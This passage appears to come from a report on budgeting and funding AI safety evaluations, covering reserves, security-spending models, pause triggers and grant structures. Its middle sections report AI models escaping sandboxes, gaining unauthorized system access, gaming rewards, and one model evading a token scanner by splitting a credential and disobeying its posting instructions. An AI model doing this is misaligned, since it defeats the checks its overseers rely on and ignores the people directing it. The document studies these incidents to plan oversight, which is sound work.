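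These ratios are at most a rough check, because AI evaluations differ so much from most IT projects. No public account of an AI evaluation gives both a planned budget and a final cost, so there are no better ratios to replace them. A team could start recording its own budgets and costs, but it would need 29 rounds, or more than seven years at four a year, to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the most expensive tenth (the chance over n rounds is 1 − 0.9^n).

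By then the early rounds would be of little use in estimating the cost of new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes checks that the company began asking outside testers to make in the summer of 2026, after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Before running an evaluation, testers should have the model try to break out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) and should confirm that every challenge has a solution. They should also monitor each run as it happens. The cost of a hacking evaluation from 2025 is already a poor guide to the cost of one that includes these checks.

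Cost ratios also don't measure whether a round finishes before the developer replaces the model, which is what worries a safety planner most. A round that finished exactly on budget but a month after the replacement would count as a perfect forecast.

The method is still worth using for ordinary work such as building software or recruiting participants, because other fields have long records of it. Planners have to work through scenarios instead for new releases and saturation. Logging planned cost, final cost and the reason for any difference takes little effort, and several evaluators who pooled their logs could collect 29 rounds in a year or two.

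### Spending now or waiting for an attack

Keeping a reserve means leaving some safeguards unbought for now. Economists who study computer security have worked out when that makes sense.

In 2003, Gordon and Loeb, whose 37% ceiling on security spending was described earlier, worked with William Lucyshyn and treated the chance to postpone a purchase as an option with its own value. A company can't recover the money it spends on a safeguard, but if it waits, it may learn whether it needs one.

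A simple version of the reasoning uses three quantities. A threat is real with probability q, a safeguard against it costs C, and the company would lose A before it could react. Buying now costs C. Waiting costs q × (A + C) on average, because the company suffers the loss and buys the safeguard only if the threat is real. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

q × A < (1 − q) × C.

Suppose q is 30%, C is $1 million and A is $500,000. Waiting then costs $450,000 on average, less than half the price of buying now. If the first loss, A, were $10 million instead, waiting would cost $3.3 million on average.

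The calculation assumes the company notices the first loss. Suppose A is $500,000 again, but there is a 50% chance nobody notices the loss, and an unnoticed threat causes another $10 million of damage. The average cost of waiting rises from $450,000 to $1.8 million, so the company should buy the safeguard now.

Böhme and Moore (2010) added an attacker who adapts. In their "iterated weakest link" model, a defender faces 25 possible attacks on a $1 million asset that earns 5% a round. The defender knows the price of each defense but knows only roughly how hard each attack is. The attacker knows exactly how hard each one is, and each round uses the cheapest attack the defender hasn't blocked, if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

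They compared a defender who has to buy everything at the start with one who can add defenses after seeing what the attacker does.

| Uncertainty about the attacks | None | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses bought, one chance only | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenses bought at the start, more allowed later | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack, one chance only | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
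| Rounds with an attack, more allowed later | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys three fewer defenses and suffers more attacks than one who must choose every defense at the start, but earns a 53% return on security spending instead of 31%. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy doesn't know which defenses to choose and buys none, while one who can buy more later still finds it worth starting.

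Two details of the model limit how far it applies to an AI developer. Some defenses need a large upfront investment, and when Böhme and Moore included such costs, the defender bought more in advance at moderate levels of uncertainty. The model also counts only the defender's own losses, and Böhme and Moore point out that public policy may need to correct for this when other people bear part of the damage.

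Testing before release can make the waiting strategy work better. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work during software development, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about the flaws and makes attacks more expensive. In Böhme and Moore's table, cutting the uncertainty from 4 to 1 reduces the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1%, with the attacker's costs unchanged.

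*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines how well a defender can do with no forecast. The defender has a fixed budget to spread over the routes into a system, and each dollar spent on a route makes it more expensive for an attacker to use. The attacker sees the whole allocation and chooses a path. After each attack, the defender learns which path was used and shifts part of the budget toward the routes on it, favoring those that are cheap to defend.

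They measured success by the attacker's return, the gain from attacks divided by their cost. Over enough rounds, this defender holds the return to within any chosen margin of what the best fixed plan would achieve, even one made knowing every weakness in advance. The number of rounds needed is at least proportional to one over the margin, so getting within 1% takes roughly ten times as many rounds as within 10%.

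The defender has to move the money gradually. In one example, a company has a public web server with a more valuable database behind it. Splitting the budget evenly between them limits the attacker's return to 1. Spending everything on the web server raises the return to 5, and spending everything on the database means the web server costs nothing to attack. A developer that puts its whole reserve into preventing a repeat of the latest incident also makes the mistake of protecting one target and neglecting the rest.

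All three models assume that the defender can survive its losses and observe them. In the 2003 argument, the company must survive the first loss to buy the safeguard afterward. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack in every round would take only half of what the asset earns. Barth and colleagues explicitly require that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender be able to observe past attacks. Their defender spends nothing at first, so the first attack meets no defense.

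Many AI failures fit those conditions. If customers find a way to make a model write spam, the developer can read the logs and improve the filter. A model helping someone build a biological weapon fails the first condition, and so does the theft of a model's weights, since nobody can get the copies back. A model that sabotages work and hides the evidence fails the second. For dangers like these, a developer needs to pay for safeguards before anything goes wrong.

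Losses can also go unnoticed for ordinary reasons, such as limited monitoring, so a company that plans to react to incidents has to budget first for detecting them. Anthropic monitored much of its models' internal work but generally reviewed only samples of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. In July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own models' unauthorized access.

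### A model that worked for longer

A developer can notice some failures and recover from them by first giving a new model to a few closely watched users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company did this with a model built to work on its own for very long periods.

In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and to post its results only to Slack. The task's public instructions said to post them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

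On another problem, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it where the scanner wouldn't detect it. Checks that approved or blocked one action at a time weren't enough, because each step could look harmless.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behavior, and the company paused access. It then built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and wrote a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It also let users see more of what the model was doing. A budget line for testing the next model would have covered little of this work, because the need for it arose from the model running unsupervised for longer.

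Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. One was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. Someone outside the company might have rated it as more severe.

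OpenAI doesn't say how many people did the repairs or what they cost, so the case shows what a reserve has to pay for but not how large it should be. A surprise can also create an ongoing expense. The monitor has to run for as long as people use the model, so the next year's plan has to move its cost from the reserve to standing capacity.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to work on safety. OpenAI was responding to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. This policy links safeguards to dangerous abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that it required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards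 were in place.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's August account list what each company stopped. Most of it was reinforcement learning.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
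| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Less than five weeks |

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total and has published a figure only for the new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (the computation that runs the models). That rate varies a lot between workloads.

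Anthropic had already used a different kind of slack that year, in its schedule and staffing. In February, it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

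At $150 an hour, 150 engineers cost $900,000 a week, so the hypothetical team's $2.1 million reserve would cover them for a little over two weeks. A large developer can keep a small safety reserve if it is willing to take people off products in an emergency, but an evaluation nonprofit has no product staff to reassign.

Incidents can also stop testing. An outside team that had planned to test Anthropic's unreleased models for hacking ability in early August would have had to pay its staff while it waited, then pay for the new checks once work resumed.

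Outsiders can't easily judge how much the slowdowns improved safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) cites both slowdowns as reported by the companies themselves, and argues that companies' safety claims are generally too vague to verify. She thinks companies should keep slowing down when they need to, and could slow down more.

Anthropic at least reports a failure along with its fixes. Its pre-release audits did not reveal that its models could misbehave so badly. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

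### Triggers and who may pull them

A trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that releases reserve money or requires a new plan. People should be able to observe it without commissioning a study, and the plan should state what happens next, how much money is released and who decides. The threshold should be set early because a few weeks before a launch, everyone knows whose work a pause would delay, and that can bias the choice of threshold.

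OpenAI's rule for its most serious monitoring alerts has most of these features. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove first that the danger is real. OpenAI made the Astra decision on the same basis, acting on evidence that the model *might* have reached the limit.

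A trigger can fail when people dismiss the warning. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing these warnings. It might also help to require a second opinion from someone who doesn't need the environment for their own work.

Triggers for saturation have to fire early because new tests take months to build. METR's expanded test suite was unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours. If a replacement takes three months and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, work should start when the strongest model reaches about nine hours. But Claude Opus 4.5 was below nine hours and Opus 4.6 was already above it, so the team would have started late. A safer rule would start the work at nine hours or on a set date, whichever comes first.

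For the invented team, a list of triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | What it releases | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| An unplanned release, or major new tools for an old model | One round, $0.6 million | Head of testing |
| The strongest model reaches half the suite's upper limit | $1 million for new tasks | Head of testing |
| A round's expected cost rises 25% above plan | A review, then more money or fewer tests | Head of testing and finance |
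| A serious alert that nobody can explain within 30 minutes | An immediate pause | Anyone on call |
| Half the reserve is gone | A new plan for the rest of the year | The sponsor |

Pausing should require fewer approvals than resuming. A mistaken pause of a few hours usually does little harm, so the person on call can decide alone. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should decide when to resume, using conditions written down when the pause began. Anthropic did something similar with its reassigned engineers, whose teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work.

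The team should also record which triggers were false alarms. If most of the triggers that fire are false alarms, people will start to ignore them, and the threshold needs changing.

### Whether AI can supply the extra hands

AI agents look like an ideal reserve, since a team can start a thousand in the morning and stop paying for them that evening. They are already useful for some safety work. Anthropic used automated monitors to check transcripts of its recent evaluations for escapes, and it has its models search for weaknesses in its sandboxes. OpenAI's monitoring passes suspicious activity to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators.

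AI models are much less useful for deciding what to test. METR thought poorly of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that requires judgment. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is this hard to check, so a planner can't count on having good AI-designed tests by any particular date.

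Surprises tend to need human judgment. Anthropic had Claude work on fixing alignment failures, with encouraging results, but cautioned that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark exists to measure them. An automated researcher can test hundreds of fixes against a benchmark, but someone still has to notice that the model has started behaving strangely and decide how to measure it.

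More AI work can also create more work for people. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and problems came in faster than staff could fix them. Twice as many automated reviewers would have found more problems for the same number of people to judge.

AI may also be unavailable in an emergency. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. Agents doing safety work there would have stopped too. OpenAI later prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved workloads to more secure systems, but a plan that depends on AI for extra capacity should still include enough people to manage without it for a few weeks.

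### A year in which everything runs over

Suppose the invented team faces two releases during the year that it hadn't planned for, and its test suite saturates early. The two extra rounds cost $1.2 million, and another set of tests costs $1 million. Suppose also that all six rounds cost 50% more than planned.

| Event | Cost | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | | $2.1 million |
| Two extra releases | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
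| One early saturation | $1.0 million | −$0.1 million |
| All six rounds run 50% over | $1.8 million | −$1.9 million |

The reserve can cover any one of these problems, but any two would exhaust it. A planner who considered the problems independent might accept that risk, because two in one year would seem unlikely.

Fast progress can cause all three at once. Developers have more new models to release, the models reach the top of the test suite sooner, and evaluators need longer tasks, which cost more to run. Several of these happened to METR in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. The three newer Claude models it reported on between September and November therefore arrived when its tests were already short of hard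 tasks.

The effect on the reserve can be large. Suppose each of the three problems has a 20% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, all three happen in 0.8% of years, and a reserve of $2.2 million is enough in 96% of years.

Now suppose that one year in five is a fast year, in which each problem has an 80% chance of occurring, and that in other years each has a 5% chance. Each problem still has a 20% chance overall, but all three occur together in about 10% of years, and the team needs $4 million to be covered 95% of the time. A planner could estimate each risk correctly and still hold back little more than half that amount.

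These probabilities are invented, and nobody has enough data to estimate the real ones. A planner can avoid the worst of the problem by estimating the total cost of a year of very fast progress instead of adding up separate allowances for each risk.

### More money, fewer tests or a later release

Raising the reserve to $4 million would cover the whole bad year and increase the budget by 18%, to $12.4 million. With the probabilities above, none of the three problems would occur in about two-thirds of years, and the reserve would go unspent. Managers will be tempted to spend it on something else in those years unless the rules let the team carry it forward. For a nonprofit, that depends on the terms of its grants. Extra money also helps only if the team can find people to hire, so some of the increase should go to retainers for outside experts who already know the team's tools.

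Reducing the scope saves money immediately. At the higher price, the six rounds cost $0.9 million each, so dropping two would save $1.8 million and nearly close the gap, but two models would then be released untested. Running smaller rounds is less drastic. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. This is much cheaper than a full round, but it leaves the evaluator dependent on the developer's evidence. METR also gave Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 tasks, which was meant to give a quick upper limit but couldn't provide one.

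Delaying a release is the only one of the three remedies that addresses the cause. Combining two versions into one release permanently saves the cost of testing one model, but moving a release into January only shifts that cost to the next budget. Postponing the public release also does nothing to prevent harm inside the company if staff keep using the model.

Delay is probably the developer's most expensive choice. In the earlier invented example, holding back a single release cost $10 million, about five times the team's $1.9 million shortfall. A developer should therefore pay for the extra work if it can find qualified people, and delay the release if it can't find them in time. It should cut a test that could reveal a catastrophic danger only as a last resort, even though that cut is the easiest to make and the hardest for outsiders to notice.

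An outside evaluator usually can't postpone a release and may have no one to ask for more money late in the year, so it will often have to drop some tests. Its report should name them so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a reassuring one.

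## How funders can pay for work whose target moves

Foundations, government agencies and private donors pay for much of the AI testing that happens outside the companies. Like the companies, they may get the results of a test after the model's successor is out, but they have fewer ways to respond. A developer knows roughly when its next model will be ready and can delay the release, while a funder usually learns the date when everyone else does. Anthropic could reassign 150 of its own engineers in 2026, but a funder has to find an organization, review its proposal and wait for it to hire.

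If work starts six months after the application, the time horizon of the strongest models grows by a factor of about 3.2 in between. Over a two-year grant it would grow about a hundredfold at the current rate, so an applicant who describes the second year's tests in detail is mostly guessing.

Grantees also need steady funding. An evaluator can't lay off its staff when no model is due and rehire them when one appears, because by then they will have taken other jobs, quite possibly at AI companies. The funder therefore has to commit to paying staff for longer than it can sensibly commit to a particular test.

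### Who pays for outside testing now

In late 2025, METR asked donors for about $15 million for 2026, or about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. It already skips some model releases because its capacity is limited. Nearly all its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. By June 2026, donations had allowed METR to hire more researchers and give some of its best contractors full-time jobs.

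Smaller evaluators may depend on a handful of customers. *Third-Party Evals*, a talk by the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, describes a one-year-old company with four research engineers. It had worked on evaluations with two AI labs, one government and one research grant maker. If those four customers paid equally, losing one would mean losing the funding for about one engineer.

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. In October 2025, its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year for the next four years to "maintain current operations". Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, equal to half the £240 million planned over four years.

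The institute also makes grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program offering up to £200,000 per project. That is about $267,000, slightly less than the hypothetical 50-task evaluation would cost.

Testers are struggling to keep up even when they have money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that computing costs were making bigger security tests too expensive. Testers often had to share a single capped connection to a model, so they couldn't run a large evaluation before release. A bigger grant would pay for the computing but wouldn't lift the cap.

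Some test materials are also expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a security benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty such flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, or 10 to 20 times as much as the tasks and human baselines in the hypothetical evaluation. They could also suddenly lose their value if the software makers fixed them. The buyer would have to choose between reporting the flaws to protect the software's users and keeping them secret to preserve the test.

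One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but a model would be probing real systems soon after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

### Five ways to pay

| Form | Who loses if the target moves | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deliverable | The funder, who gets an outdated product | Hardly at all, since the report can arrive on time |
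| Stages with reviews | The funder loses one stage, and staff may lose their jobs | At the next review, if the reviewers are willing to stop |
| Unrestricted support | The funder, though the team can change its plans | Slowly, through missed releases and late results |
| Prize | The entrants | Nobody wins, or a new model makes winning easy |
| Pooled fund for shared tests | All the members | The tests leak or saturate for everyone at once |

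A grant for a fixed deliverable suits work that will outlast the current models. For example, METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. Software like that stays useful when a new model arrives, but a report on one named model may not. A funder can ask the grantee to test whatever model is strongest on the delivery date, but the grantee then carries the risk that the newest model costs far more to run. It would be fairer to agree on the number of runs and pay their actual price.

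Paying a grant in stages limits what the funder can lose, but it makes hiring harder. Suppose a two-year grant has four reviews and an 80% chance of passing each one. A person who joins at the start has a 41% chance of being paid to the end, and a good engineer with other offers may well decline. Slow reviews make this worse, because a team of four needs about $300,000 to keep going during a three-month wait for a decision. The funder should pay for that time, or promise several months' notice before the money stops.

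Unrestricted support lets a team change its plans without asking permission. The funder then has to judge the team by measures such as the share of major model releases it tested, how long each result took and which tests it dropped, rather than by a list of promised products.

Funders can also pay for a task that doesn't depend on any particular model. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. METR thinks assessing companies periodically is much more promising than assessing a single model at its release. A promise to assess four companies every year still makes sense however many models they release, although the team will need new tests.

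Prizes and competitions can bring in many people quickly. METR helped run a "man vs machine" hackathon to collect data on how much AI speeds up new software projects, and over 100 coders took part. METR's second productivity study had 57 developers. But prizes are a poor way to pay salaries. A $500,000 prize with ten equally good entrants is worth $50,000 to each on average, so a team that had to spend $100,000 on its entry would lose money on average unless someone else covered the expense.

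Pooled funds make the most sense for expensive tests that several organizations need. Twenty unpublished flaws at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 million, or $300,000 for each of five members. Without a pool, each organization may build its own test. Cisco built its own for its security models because, it told Axios, it had no better way to measure them. But every additional member makes a leak more likely, so the pool might let one trusted team run the tests and give the other members only the transcripts.

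Most funders will want to combine guaranteed, staged and reserve funding. A $3 million grant over two years might guarantee $2 million for salaries, enough for about three people, and provide $600,000 in stages for new tests. The funder would hold the remaining $400,000 and pay it within ten days of a model release that the team hadn't planned for. The grant should also let the team carry unspent money into the next year. DSIT can now do this with some of its research funding when projects are unavoidably delayed.

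### A grant that ARIA canceled

The clearest example of a funder changing course is ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials with mathematical guarantees of safety.

ARIA planned to give one nonprofit £18 million, nearly a third of the program's money, to develop the machine-learning part. According to its *Funding opportunities*, ARIA first set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Applications for the main award were due on October 1, 2025, and ARIA (2025) expected the winner to work from the start of 2026 until the end of 2027.

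ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway, so paying a special team to develop them seemed much less valuable.

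Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that the £18 million went instead to the program's tools, which are open-source software for AI agents to produce machine-checked proofs and for people to review them. ARIA also dropped its original hope of building international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers", because such agreement had become less likely in the near future. It now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

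Dalrymple's forecast looks right so far. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, solved 163 of the 230 machine-checked proof tasks that Arnal and colleagues gave it in 2026. If ARIA had signed an £18 million contract at the start, it would have had to break it or keep paying for work it no longer wanted. The first stage cost at most £1 million, about 6% of the main award, although the applicants also lost months of work.

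The decision took very little time. Dalrymple had already concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, but he hadn't thought of stopping the selection so close to the deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it, and the chief executive agreed on a call. Few foundations let a program director reverse an £18 million plan so easily. Even at ARIA, Dalrymple needed a colleague to point out that he could, so putting "make no award" on the agenda of every review would help.

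Teams funded by ARIA's newer cybersecurity grants will work in eight-week sprints, with a separate red team attacking what they build, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA reviews applications quarterly, and may make no awards in a given round or pause the call. At the current rate, models' time horizon grows by about 40% in eight weeks, which is much easier to plan for than a hundredfold increase.

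### Spending now or waiting

ARIA saved money by not paying early for abilities that were about to become widely available. Some funders might reasonably consider holding back more of their money for the same reason.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives the classic argument for waiting. Ord calls it nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see its form or the best way to deal with it. Someone who starts too early may solve the wrong problem, or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

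Ord also gives four reasons to start early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes. People can use new skills for longer if they learn them early. Money and recruits can bring in more of both, and Ord thought early work of this kind could plausibly be ten times as valuable. The fourth reason, which he was least sure about, is that some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the last minute won't speed it up much.

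Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule it is now time for research on specific risks.

His distinction is still useful over shorter periods. At the current rate, the time horizon grows about 32-fold in 18 months, so a detailed test designed now for a model 18 months away probably won't suit it. An evaluator trained today will probably still be useful then. That supports long grants for people and tools, and short ones for particular tests. But a commenter on Ord's essay objected that doing concrete research teaches things that general planning would not, and attracts people who want to do research. A funder that paid only for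 training and recruitment would miss both benefits.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to put numbers on the question. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) They imagined a single funder with about $4 billion for AI risk, who chooses each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI development. The rest of the money grows, by 20% a year at first and 8.5% after ten years. If p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and S(t) is the chance that it goes well if it does, the funder tries to maximize

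∫ p(t) × S(t) dt.

S(t) depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up by time t. It follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last dollars achieve little and the middle ones achieve a lot. The model also includes diminishing returns to spending in any one year, competition that makes influence more expensive, and a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes and anything else that could make the work useless.

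Under these assumptions, the best average share of the money to spend each year between 2022 and 2030 was roughly as follows. Ranges are given because figures within the paper differ slightly.

| Difficulty of success | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. The expected arrival date of AGI matters most when success is hard. If AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly to have any effect, but if it is decades away, it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the point where extra spending helps most. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 date, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 date.

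In the model, funders who could spend 10% of their money during a six-month warning before AGI arrives would do 36% better than with no warning. The prospect of a warning also made it best to spend more before it came.

A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated what a funder gains by correcting a wrong belief about when AI will arrive. A funder who was nearly certain of a medium timeline and switched to a short one did 40% better. Switching the other way helped by only 20%, so in this model it is worse to be surprised by early AI than by late AI.

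None of these percentages should go straight into a budget. The researchers guessed the inputs, treated all the funders as one, and acknowledged that their model handles other people's research poorly. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which the best spending rate is also higher if AI is near, but never exceeds 5% a year. Its author says the model is wrong, though perhaps still useful. If AI arrives early, the two models' spending rates differ by a factor of up to seven.

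A funder's savings can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role, and the cryptocurrency company behind it went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

The best reason to wait on evaluations is that AI may soon do more of the work. Falling computing prices alone would save little. In the $301,000 example, model runs, hardware, grading and repairs come to about $32,000. Halving their price would save $16,000, or 5% of the total, and the newest models may well cost more to run. Waiting would save a large share only if AI could also write the tasks and replace the human baselines, but so far models are poor at designing evaluations.

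But skilled teams take a long time to build, as the organizers of the biology trial found. A funder who waits for a clear emergency may find that all the good evaluators are already busy. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can say precisely when AI will transform the world and that people should plan a portfolio of work with that in mind. A funder could therefore pay for training and tools now, buy tests a few months at a time, and save some money in case advanced AI comes later than expected.

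### Who should pay

AI developers are the obvious source of funding. Their spending rises as they build more and larger models, so payments tied to it would rise roughly in line with the need for testing. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's research compute spending in 2025, a 0.4% levy on that company alone would have raised about $16 million, slightly more than METR asked for to cover all three of its areas of work. But revenue from the levy would fall if investors lost interest in AI, while models already in use would still need monitoring.

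Donors currently subsidize AI companies, as they did when METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks without payment. METR wanted to work unpaid because it doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It considers independent money crucial to its accuracy and its freedom to choose what to study.

An evaluator paid directly by a developer has a good reason to be lenient, even if its staff are honest, because the developer can give the next contract to someone else. Tech Policy Press published a proposal that draws this lesson from the Enron accounting scandal and calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the testing that AI needs. It recommends that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. This would make an evaluator less likely to lose business over one unfavorable report, but the companies could still underfund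 the pool together. It would be safer to set their contributions by a formula for several years and let people from outside the industry choose the evaluators.

Developers can also contribute free tokens. METR uses significant amounts of them from AI companies, and a funder could reduce this dependence by promising to buy tokens if a company stopped giving them away. This would work only for public models, because only the developer can provide access to unreleased ones. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". He sees short testing windows and limited access as consequences.

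Governments accept contributions in kind as well. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, more than the government's extra money for the AI Security Institute. Accepting credits from these companies creates a smaller conflict of interest in biosecurity work than in testing their models. But credits can't pay a biologist's salary, and a program built around them may find it hard to switch suppliers.

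Refusing company money doesn't settle every doubt about independence. Huo notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that questions remain about the field's science and independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

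The field is small, so a funder that ruled out every evaluator with a friend, spouse or former job at an AI company might have few left. It seems more realistic to have evaluators disclose such ties and to keep them off the cases those ties affect. Paying to train evaluators from other fields would help more in the long run.

Legislation could create steadier demand for AI audits. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the proposed FRONTIER Act would establish independent verification as a field, which could give insurers the evidence they need to start covering catastrophic AI risks. But if each company chose and paid its own auditor, the conflict of interest seen at Enron would return. A sudden legal requirement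 would also send a lot of work to organizations that may have only four engineers, so someone has to pay for training before the law takes effect.

The fairest arrangement would probably have developers pay for routine tests through a fund they don't control. Donors and governments could then focus on work that companies have little reason to support, such as new kinds of tests and investigations that might embarrass them. They could also require grantees to publish the limits on their access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that none of OpenAI's four new outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem really able to talk to employees.
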